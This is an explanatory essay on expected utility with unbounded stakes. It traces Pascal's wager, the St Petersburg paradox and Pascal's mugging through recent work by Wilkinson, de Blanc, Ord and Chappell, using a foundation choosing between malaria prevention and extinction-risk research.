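# Speculative high-stakes arguments, evidence-backed near-term risks and the problem of unbounded expected utility

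## The question and the terms needed to state it

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational person should choose when the results are uncertain. The person multiplies the value of each possible result, whether good or bad, by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and chooses the option with the largest total. This advice is rarely controversial for ordinary bets, but it becomes so when an argument combines enormous stakes with very little evidence, because large enough stakes can make up for almost any weakness in the evidence. Philosophers and economists have argued about versions of this problem for three centuries, and donors and governments now face it when deciding how to allocate money.

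A foundation has $1 million and two applicants. One distributes medicine that protects young children from malaria during the four months of the year when infections peak. According to *Our Top Charities*, by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, it costs about $7 to protect a child, and GiveWell's grants to this work in 2022–2024 saved a life for roughly every $4,000. That average is uncertain. The estimates in GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* range from about $2,000 to $7,000 per death averted, depending on the location, and GiveWell is unsure whether other donors would have paid for the campaigns anyway. At $4,000 a life, the foundation can expect to save about 250 people.

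The other applicant wants to lower the chance that humanity dies out. No trial can measure the effect of such a project, and the case for it rests on a chain of reasoning. Suppose the foundation's staff judge that the money would cut the chance of extinction by one in 100 million (the numbers for this applicant are invented). About eight billion people are alive, so the project would save 80 lives in expectation, fewer than the malaria programme. But extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. If the staff add a trillion future people to the lives at stake, the same one in 100 million adds 10,000 expected lives saved, forty times the malaria figure, even though the staff have learned nothing new about the project.

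The staff could decide that the applicant's evidence is thin and cut their probability by a factor of a thousand, but a future population a thousand times larger would cancel the cut. Expected value depends only on the probability and the value at stake, so weak evidence can affect it only by lowering the probability. As long as the probability stays above zero and the stakes have no limit, some larger stake will offset the reduction.

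### Expected value, expected utility and credence

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a bet that costs $1 to play. The player wins $3 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, ending up $2 ahead or $1 behind. The expected value of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2, or 50 cents. Not playing is worth 0, so someone who cares only about expected money should play. If the prize for heads were $2, playing would also have an expected value of 0, and that person could choose either option.

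*Expected utility* is the same sum taken over utilities, which are numbers that represent how a person ranks outcomes and gambles, whether or not money is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example of how to assign these numbers. Someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam is given a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If the person is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

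Why should anyone obey the sum? The most influential answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which starts from four conditions on preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
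- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third thing.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person meets all four conditions exactly when some set of utilities represents that person as maximising expected utility. Anyone who rejects expected utility maximisation therefore has to reject at least one of the conditions, and can lose money as a result. For example, a person who holds A and prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, and will end up with A again and less money. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

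Critics have challenged these conditions. Many people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10, which would violate continuity, but the same people will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, despite the small risk of being killed. The economist Maurice Allais gave a counterexample to independence that is harder to dismiss. Many people would take $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair produces the second pair, so this switch violates independence. Many people who understand this still do not feel irrational.

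The theorem covers only a finite set of outcomes, so it does not by itself apply to gambles with infinitely many possible prizes. It also leaves people free to decide how much utility each outcome has. The four conditions do not require a trillion lives to be a thousand times as good as a billion. The foundation's staff added that assumption when they counted every life equally, with no limit on the number of lives.

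The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are known, as in a lottery. In practice, people usually have to estimate them. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have good weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how reliable they are and whether they apply to that day. Her *credence* in good weather is her degree of confidence in it, expressed as a probability. A *prior* is the credence, or spread of probabilities, that someone holds before taking a piece of evidence into account. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the case for expected utility to choices like the mountaineer's, using credences in place of known probabilities.

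Two more terms describe the support for a credence. A *documented risk*, such as malaria, is one whose frequency, size or response to intervention somebody has measured. A *speculative argument* has key premises that rest on reasoning or models, with little direct observation or track record to support them. Such an argument may still be correct. The distinction is a matter of degree, since even GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life includes a guess about what other donors would have done.

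### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

The oldest version of the problem involves an infinite reward. In the *Pensées*, which appeared in 1670 after his death, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God, or at least take steps towards belief, because it is the best bet. He offered this in place of a proof that God exists. Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f be whatever finite gain or loss belief brings if God does not. On the usual reading, the expected utility of wagering for God is

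∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞

while wagering against God has only a finite expected utility. The size of p makes no difference as long as it is above zero.

Critics have raised many objections to the wager, and several concern its infinite utility. If a god who admits only atheists to heaven is also possible, then atheism has infinite expected utility too, and the calculation no longer favours belief. Others deny that infinite utility makes sense, or that a human being could enjoy an infinite reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes that an infinitely good outcome also violates continuity. Any lottery with a positive chance of heaven is better than every finite good, so no mixture of heaven and a worse outcome is exactly as good as a finite good ranked between them. Someone who accepts von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which include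 continuity, can therefore decline the wager on principle.

The next puzzle has no infinite prize. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised it in a letter of 1713, using a die, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin in 1728. In the modern form, somebody flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each possible ending adds exactly $1 to the expected value:

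(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The expected winnings add up to more than any finite number, which seems to imply that any entry fee is worth paying, even though three players in four will win $4 or less. The game is called the St Petersburg paradox because Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, discussed it in the journal of the St Petersburg academy in 1738.

Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli both replied that money matters less the more of it one has. If utility grows only as the square root of the winnings, Cramer's game (with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on) is worth about 2.9 coins. This was a great advance in the theory of value, but it does not solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the reason to the mathematician Karl Menger in 1934. If the prizes are raised to make up for the falling value of money, so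 that the player wins 2, 4, 8 and so on units of *utility*, the expected utility is infinite again. Every prize is still finite, but the prizes must grow in utility without limit.

The third case needs only one finite payoff. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing that many 3s. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

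The threat is almost certainly empty, but an expected-utility calculation multiplies the small probability that it is real by 3↑↑↑↑3, the number of threatened victims. Yudkowsky used Solomonoff induction, a formal method for setting priors that gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer the computer program needed to specify it. Magic powers take a long program to specify, so the prior is tiny. But the number of victims takes only a few extra symbols, so including it barely lowers the probability further. Yudkowsky's illustration of a tiny probability is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

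In the comments on the post, one reader objected, as critics of the wager do, that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A tie is easy to argue for when the payoffs are infinite, but with finite payoffs the two probabilities would have to match exactly, because even a tiny imbalance multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 outweighs the five dollars. Yudkowsky worried that an artificial intelligence would follow the calculation where a person would dismiss it. He had no solution, and wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay.

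Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue with more modest numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to repay Pascal a larger sum tomorrow if Pascal hands over his wallet now. Pascal gives him perhaps one chance in 1,000 of returning ten times the money, and when the offer rises to 2,000 times, he replies that so large a repayment is much less likely. The mugger then claims magic powers and, before making a new offer, asks how probable it is that he will deliver on *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The promise is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

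By this point, Pascal has conceded to the mugger that his utility has no upper bound, that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and that he is not averse to risk and does not discount the future. He has also agreed to keep his credence fixed as the promised reward grows, which he refused to do when the mugger was offering livres. When he admits doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that the offer is "strictly finite".

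The argument also works without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a mugger in a pub who wants a pint appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. This mugger is much closer to the foundation's second applicant, who may be honest, well informed and right.

### Three separate worries

People who refuse the mugger usually raise several distinct objections at once: the chance that he will keep his promise is absurdly small, there is no good reason to believe him, and he can always promise more.

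A tiny probability can be well founded. A shuffled deck of cards has about one chance in 8 × 10^67 of landing in any particular order. This is far smaller than the credence Pascal gives the mugger, but anyone can derive it by counting the possible orders. A one-in-a-million chance in a fair lottery is just as exact. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon used mortality tables to put the odds against a 56-year-old man dying within the next 24 hours at 10,189 to 1. He concluded that people may disregard chances of about one in 10,000, since a man of that age gives no thought to dying within the day.

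A fairly high probability estimate can also rest on little evidence. For example, someone may assign a 30% chance to an unprecedented event, such as a war started within twenty years by a technology that hasn't been built yet, with almost no evidence for the figure. Rules about ignoring small probabilities don't apply to a 30% chance.

Unbounded payoffs are a separate problem from weak evidence. In the St Petersburg game, every probability is known exactly, and the problem arises because the prizes keep doubling without limit. A charity that promises to save fifty lives on the basis of one bad study has weak evidence, but the stakes are bounded.

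Expected utility theory has three parts: utilities, probabilities, and the rule that combines them. A ceiling would change the utilities. The objection about poor support concerns the probabilities, which the theory treats as single exact numbers however weak the evidence for them. Rounding very small probabilities down to zero changes the rule. Fixing a problem in one part can leave problems in the others. For instance, capping utility would protect Pascal from ever larger promises, but the foundation still wouldn't know how far to trust its probability of one in 100 million.

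The main positions differ over which part of the argument, if any, should change. One is that when the stakes are high, a credence well short of conviction is enough to justify serious effort. A bolder position, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that for any sure good and any tiny probability, there is a finite payoff large enough to make a gamble with that probability of success better than the sure good. Other writers insist that credence must be based on evidence, so a claim with little evidence should not change a decision merely because the stakes it describes are large. Another group would limit the calculation, either by capping utility or by disregarding probabilities below some threshold. And some argue that documented harms should come first in public decisions, because officials spend other people's money and restrict what those people may do.

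## How expected value can grow without new evidence

The foundation's staff can offset any reduction in their probability estimate by imagining a larger future. Writers who defend work to prevent extinction sometimes seriously argue this way. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, quotes an example from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who was responding to Thorstad's criticism of the case for such work.

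The blogger Bentham's Bulldog starts with an estimate that the future could contain 10^52 happy people, and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right. The expected number is then 10^48, so an action that lowers the risk of extinction by only one in 10^20 adds 10^28 expected lives. Bentham's Bulldog then suggests that our descendants might find a system in which every fixed addition of energy doubles the number of happy minds, which could allow something like 2^(one quadrillion) of them. The blogger wouldn't bet on this, but supposes it has a one-in-a-trillion chance. Finally, the blogger argues that if there is any chance of infinitely many happy minds, the expected number is infinite.

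The multiplication is correct. 10^52 has 53 digits, and 2^(one quadrillion) has about 301 trillion. Multiplying either number by a probability of one in a trillion removes twelve digits. Thorstad would readily assign a probability below 10^-100 to a deliberately silly scenario in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. A probability of 10^-100 would reduce 10^52 people to practically none in expectation, but it would take only 100 digits off the larger number. To get back to 10^48 people, the blogger would need a probability with about 301 trillion zeros after the decimal point, and nobody can judge probabilities that finely.

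Bentham's Bulldog learned nothing about energy, minds or the odds of survival between giving one figure and the next. Thorstad objects that the probabilities come without any substantial new argument for the claims they are attached to.

As long as the numbers are finite, raising them widens the extinction project's lead over the malaria programme in expected value. Making them infinite removes that lead, because a child who survives malaria might grow up to help bring about the infinitely many minds. The malaria programme therefore also has some chance of that outcome, so its expected value is infinite too.

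### How fast the probability has to fall

Whether the growth ever stops depends on how quickly probability falls as the payoff rises. Take a payoff V that is never negative, and write P(V > v) for the chance that it exceeds some amount v. The expected value is the area under the graph of that chance:

E(V) = ∫ P(V > v) dv, from v = 0 upwards

The area is finite only if P(V > v) falls faster than 1/v. Suppose that V is at least 1 and that the chance of exceeding v is v^(−a), a pattern that statisticians call a power law. The expected value is a/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1, and infinite if a is 1 or less. With a = 2 it is 2, with a = 1.1 it is 11, and with a = 1.01 it is 101. At a = 1, the payoff has a 1/10 chance of exceeding 10, a 1/100 chance of exceeding 100, and so on. Each tenfold range of payoffs adds about 2.3 to the expected value, and there is no last range. (Falling slightly faster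 than 1/v isn't always enough. The function 1/(v log v) does so, and the area under it is still infinite.)

The St Petersburg game lies exactly on this boundary, because the chance of winning at least v is 2/v for every prize v. The foundation's staff are on it too if they cut the probability a thousandfold each time the stakes rise a thousandfold. To keep the expected value finite, they would have to cut the probability by more than that each time. Bostrom's Pascal is further from a finite expected value, because his credence stays fixed as the stakes rise, so a = 0. The economist Martin Weitzman had the same problem when he tried to estimate the expected cost of climate change.

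Suppose the staff are 99% confident that a = 2 is realistic and give the remaining 1% to a = 1. The chance of exceeding v is then at least 0.01/v, so the expected value is infinite again. Even a small credence in a = 1 has this effect, because the heaviest-tailed model in a mixture always determines how the mixture's tail behaves.

However, the mixture's expected value is infinite only if payoffs have no upper limit. If they stop at 10^52, it is about 3.2, compared with 2 for the steeper tail alone. The average changes little unless payoffs can be far larger than any the staff had in mind.

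### A risk of extinction that keeps falling

Survival can follow the same pattern. Suppose that the chance of extinction is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second if humanity survives the first, 1/4 in the third, and in general 1/(n + 1) in century n. The chance of surviving N centuries is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The expected number of centuries survived is the sum of these chances, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows beyond any finite number. Humanity dies out eventually with probability 1, and yet its expected lifetime is infinite.

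These numbers come from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814. Ord (2023) explains it with an urn of black and white balls in *The Lindy Effect*, a study of why things that have lasted a long time often go on lasting. Someone starts by treating every possible share of black balls as equally likely, then repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). If a white ball stands for a century survived, the chance of extinction in century n is 1/(n + 1), since n − 1 white balls have come before it. The share of black balls never changes, but a long white run is evidence that it is small. Ord points out that the median length of the remaining run is n more draws, while the mean is infinite.

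The expected number of centuries of survival is infinite only if we give some credence to risks arbitrarily close to zero. If the risk is certain to be above some floor, however low, the chance of survival eventually falls exponentially and the expected number is finite. With a floor of one in 10,000 per century, and every risk above that equally likely, it is about 8.

Even without a floor, the sum grows very slowly. The expected number of centuries survived is about 16 if the count stops after a billion years, and about 225 if it stops after 10^100 years. Guaranteeing survival through the first century would double the billion-year figure to about 31 centuries. At ten billion lives a century, that is about 310 billion lives, less than a third of the trillion that the foundation's staff assumed.

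A vast total therefore requires something else, such as value that grows from century to century. If century n is n times as valuable as the first, the expected total over a billion years is about ten million times the value of the first century. If people spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, so that value grows with n³, the expected total is about 3 × 10^20 times the value of the first century.

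A faster fall in risk has a similar effect. With a risk of 1/(n + 1)² in century n, humanity has a 1/2 chance of never dying out, and it can expect to survive about five million centuries of the next billion years. The gap between 16 centuries and five million comes almost entirely from assumptions about a period that nobody has observed. Ord warns that such averages depend on durations many orders of magnitude beyond the data, and that a process missing from the model might cut them short.

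### Gains and losses that are both infinite

In the examples so far, a longer future is always better. If the future could also be terrible, the possible gains and the possible losses may each sum to infinity, and the expected value is then undefined. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that this may be true of everything anyone does. The argument applies to people who think that a life counts equally whenever and wherever someone lives it, that the better outcome is the one with the greater total value, and that the best risky option is the one with the highest expected value. The foundation's staff reasoned this way when they counted future people.

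Two games show how a gamble can lack an expected value even though every prize is finite. The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the *Pasadena game* in 2004. It uses the coin flips of the St Petersburg game, but a first head on flip n wins the player 2^n/n when n is odd and costs the same amount when n is even, so the results are +2, −2, +8/3, −4 and so on. Multiplying each by its probability gives

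1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the sum of the terms approaches 0.69. If we add two gains for every loss, the sum of the same terms approaches 1.04. Both the gains and the losses add up to infinity on their own, so reordering the terms can produce any total. The outcomes of a gamble have no correct order, so the game has no expected value.

The *Agnesi game* can result in any number v, positive or negative, with probability density 1/(π(1 + v²)). It has no expected value, although 0 looks like the obvious answer because the graph of the density is a smooth hump centred on zero. For large v, the chance of exceeding v is about 1/(πv), which is the boundary case again. The positive and negative halves of the sum are therefore both infinite, and subtracting one infinity from the other is undefined.

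### Wilkinson's model of the far future

One could dismiss such games on the grounds that nobody will ever play them. Wilkinson considers the reply that there must be some chance that somebody will, but doesn't find it decisive. A person might know enough physics to rule the game out. Also, the claim that no pattern of probabilities over outcomes has probability zero is much stronger than the claim that no outcome does. Wilkinson puts more weight on a model of how life might spread.

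The model starts far enough in the future, perhaps a thousand years or a billion, that present evidence supports no specific predictions about what comes after. If humanity or some other valuable form of life survives until then, it may live in many separate settlements. Cosmologists expect the universe's expansion to keep accelerating, which would eventually carry distant settlements too far apart for a disaster in one to reach another. Each settlement has some chance of dying out in a given year and some chance of founding a new one, and Wilkinson assumes that founding is at least as likely as dying out. The value of this period is the sum of the years each settlement lasts, multiplied by the average value of one settlement-year. Wilkinson first supposes that this average is equally likely to be positive or negative.

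The resulting distribution is complicated, so Wilkinson replaces it with a simpler one that behaves the same way, the *Aquila game*. Its probability density is c/(b + |v|√|v|), where b and c are positive constants. The chance of exceeding v falls only as 1/√v, so making v a hundred times larger cuts that chance by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of a hundred in the Agnesi game. The expected value is undefined for the same reason as before, but its positive and negative parts diverge faster.

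The result depends heavily on the assumption about how fast settlements multiply. If the yearly chance of dying out exceeds the yearly chance of founding a new settlement by some amount d, then one settlement and its descendants last 1/d settlement-years on average, which is finite. If founding is more likely than dying out, there is a real chance that the total is infinite, and Wilkinson has set infinitely valuable outcomes aside. The Aquila tail appears when the two rates are exactly equal, which would be a strange coincidence. But uncertainty about the rates can also make the expected total infinite, without that coincidence. If d is equally likely to take any value between zero and some upper limit, the average of 1/d is infinite, just as the expected lifetime was for an unknown risk of extinction.

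Wilkinson calls the model very speculative, but the argument requires only a nonzero credence, p, in it. The model then adds p × ∞ to both the positive and negative sides of the sum. Both sides are infinite however small p is, so the total is undefined whatever finite values are added. This problem affects every option, because the far future might follow the model whether the foundation pays for malaria medicine, extinction research or new carpets.

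Wilkinson gives the same reply to most objections to the details, for example, that settlements can't go on multiplying or that some exotic physical event could destroy all of them at once. The reply is that nobody knows this, so we should keep some credence in the alternative, and some credence is enough for the argument. If good lives are more likely than bad ones, or the reverse, the distribution is skewed to one side. Wilkinson calls this case the *Skewed Aquila game*, and its tails are still too heavy for it to have an expected value.

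The weakest step in the argument is from "nobody can rule this out" to "its probability is above zero". Wilkinson accepts that a reasonable person might give the Pasadena game a probability of exactly zero. A critic could also give zero probability to a model in which settlement has no limit, since any limit on the total value, however high, would make the expected value finite. But the critic would have to be completely certain that there is a limit, and Wilkinson thinks that would be overconfident.

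### Ranking options that have no expected value

None of this gives a reason to prefer the extinction project to the malaria programme. If both expected values are undefined, neither is higher and they are not equal. Expected value theory then no longer implies that saving a child is better than doing nothing. Wilkinson regards this as absurd and looks for a stronger theory that agrees with expected value wherever it exists and gives sensible answers in five test cases.

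One candidate, *relative expectation theory*, compares the outcomes of two options percentile by percentile, matching worst with worst, median with median and best with best, and then averages the differences. This works well when one option is a slightly improved copy of the other, but not when the options differ in their chance of reaching the far future.

Wilkinson's own choice is *invariant value theory*. It removes an equal, small amount of probability from the top and the bottom of an option's distribution and calculates the expected value of the rest. If the results approach a finite number as the amount removed shrinks toward zero, that number is the option's value. The Aquila game gets a value of 0 because its two sides balance however little is removed. For the harder cases, Wilkinson extends the theory by applying the same trimming to the point-by-point differences between two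 options.

| Test case | The choice | Relative expectation theory | Extended invariant value theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Change | Two breakfast cereals, with the same prospects for the future | Equally good | Equally good |
| Improving the Present | Whether to save a child, with the far future unaffected | Saving the child is better | Saving the child is better |
| Improving the Future | Whether to campaign for institutions that make good lives more likely if humanity survives | Campaigning is better | Campaigning is better |
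| Reducing Extinction Risk | Whether to raise the chance that humanity reaches the far future | No ranking | Better if the far future leans towards good, worse if it leans towards bad, equal if it is balanced |
| Multifarious Changes | Options that combine several of these effects | No ranking | A ranking in every version |

Ordinary expected value gives no ranking in any of the five. A theory that values a gamble by its average result over many repetitions gives none either, because the average over many Aquila games never converges.

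Another solution is to drop the assumption that twice the value is always twice as good in a gamble. Wilkinson shows that the problem disappears if utility rises slowly enough with large gains and falls slowly enough with large losses. The paper's example is a square root, which was also Cramer's answer to the St Petersburg game. Here a square root narrowly fails, because the chance of a utility above u would fall as 1/u, leaving the expected utility undefined. A cube root is enough, but it would also fail in a model with even larger payoffs, as with Menger's version of the St Petersburg game.

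Invariant value theory violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, and trimming both ends equally may seem arbitrary. Wilkinson defends equal trimming as the only version that gives every symmetrical gamble the value at its centre.

The theory also implies that, if the far future leans towards good, any increase in the chance of reaching it, however slight, is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. The extinction project would then be better than the malaria programme even if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 10^100 and the malaria programme saved every child on Earth. Wilkinson suspects that any faithful extension of expected value theory will have this consequence.

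So the model alone does not rank the applicants, and the extended theory puts the speculative applicant infinitely far ahead. But if bad lives in the far future are even slightly more likely than good ones, preventing extinction becomes worse than doing nothing, by a margin that no present benefit can make up. Wilkinson expects future civilisations to try to make their descendants happy and to succeed more often than chance. This is reasonable, but by construction the model describes a period about which there is no specific evidence. Wilkinson also accepts that even the extended theory might fail in a more complicated model.

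### Priors over every computable world

Wilkinson's problem starts from a particular picture of the future, whereas a result by the mathematician Peter de Blanc needs only a general method for assigning priors. De Blanc proved that expected utility can fail to have a finite value because a short computer program can specify an enormous number, the same fact that Yudkowsky's mugger relied on.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (De Blanc, 2007) begins with a simple case. An agent chooses a number, an unknown function turns it into another number, and the agent's utility depends on the result. The agent gives some positive probability to every computable function that fits the data so far, and each of these probabilities has a computable positive lower bound. If the agent's utility function is also computable, the expected utilities are finite only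 when utility is bounded.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly in an unknown environment. The proof has four steps:

1. Put all computer programs in a list, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces. No computable function stays above B for good. This is a relative of the "busy beaver" problem in the theory of computing.
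2. For each program that produces a number, construct a possible environment that runs the program and then gives the agent experiences worth at least that much utility. Unbounded utility guarantees that such experiences exist.
3. Since the lower limits on the probabilities are computable, the utilities in some of these environments grow faster than the probabilities shrink. Infinitely often, the probability times the utility is at least 1.
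4. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't settle on a finite total.

More evidence doesn't solve the problem. The environments in the proof agree with everything the agent has observed and differ only in what happens next. Under Bayes' rule, an observation never lowers the probability of a hypothesis that predicted it with certainty, so all of these environments remain in the sum.

If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The calculation gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another, so it does not prove that the agent should pay the mugger.

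The theorem has conditions that one could reject. De Blanc thinks the most questionable condition may be that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, as if people cared about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. An agent could also leave some computable environments out of its hypotheses, or have a utility function that no computer can calculate. De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be to bound utility.

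Even a well-defined utility function can leave an agent without a best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies similar idealised agents and gives an example where the agent should take a particular action at some point, but always does better by waiting one more step. The paper guarantees that a best policy exists by requiring utility to be continuous, which roughly means that a long enough stretch of history determines the total utility to any desired precision.

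### Ord's infinite numbers

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) proposes keeping unlimited value and measuring it with the hyperreal numbers, which include infinities of many different sizes. Standard arithmetic has only one positive infinity, so 1 + 1 + 1 + … and 2 + 2 + 2 + … have the same total. An endless sequence of ordinary numbers can represent a hyperreal number, so Ord represents a sum's value by the sequence of its running totals. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, which Ord calls ω. The running totals of 2 + 2 + 2 + … are 2, 4, 6, …, which is 2ω.

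Options that used to tie now have different values. The St Petersburg game is worth about log₂ ω, which is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω, and a 50% chance of playing it is worth half as much. The Agnesi game has a mean of 0. If the yearly risk of extinction is constant but unknown, and could be arbitrarily close to zero, humanity's expected lifetime is on the order of log ω years. This is a very small infinity, consistent with the slow growth from 16 centuries to 225. By the same method, an Aquila game that leans towards good outcomes would be worth some multiple of √ω.

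These values depend on choices that may seem arbitrary. Ord gets log₂ ω by adding up the contribution of each possible prize in order of size. Adding up the St Petersburg game flip by flip instead gives ω. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2, …, and whether it counts as positive or negative depends on a technical choice in constructing the hyperreals. Ord treats such questions as having no definite answer.

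This also conflicts with common sense. Someone with a guaranteed infinite benefit worth log₂ ω should be willing to exchange it for one play of the St Petersburg game, but they are certain to regret it because every possible result is finite. The objection assumes that a gamble should never be worth more than all of its possible results. Ord's best guess is that this principle fails when infinities are involved.

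Like Wilkinson's theory, Ord's restores a ranking that favours the speculative option. Under it, any ordinary chance of an infinitely valuable result, however small, beats every finite benefit. Ord accepts this as a ranking of which options are better, and notes that large finite payoffs already cause much the same problem. He thinks the solution is probably a limit on what morality can demand, so that people may sometimes choose an option that isn't the best.

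## The view that a small credence in high stakes is enough

A more cautious defence of speculative work doesn't need stakes that keep growing. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) argues that if one model of the future implies extremely high stakes and deserves 1% credence, then the expected stakes are high. This holds whatever the other 99% of a person's credence implies, unless an opposite scenario cancels the first one out.

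Suppose the foundation's staff are 99% confident that humanity will die out fairly soon anyway, so that preventing extinction now would add only 10 billion lives. They give the other 1% to a model in which humanity lasts and 100 trillion more people live. In both models, the $1 million project lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million, which means 100 expected lives in the first model and a million in the second. Weighting each by its credence gives

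0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,100

or forty times the malaria programme's 250. Almost all of this comes from a model that the staff think is probably wrong. The malaria programme comes out ahead only if their credence in that model is below about 0.015%.

Chappell's main target is an earlier paper by Thorstad on *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Thorstad argued that if this risk is high in every century, reducing it now achieves little, because the survivors soon face the next danger. Reducing it now would matter far more under the *time of perils hypothesis*, the claim that existential risk is high now and will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad judged the hypothesis to be probably false. Chappell replies that a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true is also probably false, so a critic has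 to show that its probability is vanishingly small. (Thorstad's rejoinder is that a claim this strong has to earn even 1% through argument.)

The exception for opposite scenarios is important, despite its brief mention. When a reader asked whether the 1% claim is literally true, Chappell answered that it is true of those stakes alone, and that other possibilities might still outweigh them. An opposing scenario can differ in probability and size and still cancel the first exactly, as it would if the staff also gave a 2% chance to a future with 50 trillion lives as bad as the others are good. Chappell believes that many projects could do vast good without a comparable risk of vast harm, but this is a judgement about the projects and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

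Some philosophers think we are clueless about the far future, meaning that we cannot say whether an action makes it better or worse. Chappell treats this view as one model among others. If another credible model implies that good institutions today tend to help later generations, he thinks we should follow that model, because the clueless one gives no reason to choose either way. Anthony DiGiovanni objected in the comments that this works only if every expected value is a single number. If cluelessness means that the expected value could be anything from −100 to +100, adding 1 for the optimistic model gives a range from −99 to +101, which still doesn't show whether the action is good.

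### When the argument for a tiny risk may be wrong

Chappell also draws on an argument about scientific safety reports. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and a reader also has to allow for a mistake in it. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

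P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance if it were. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would barely change even if the report had put the risk at one in a trillion.

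One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if papers in every journal received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also examine a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, which put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10^-9 per year. The analysis used an argument with about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, there is about a 0.3% chance that the argument contains an error.

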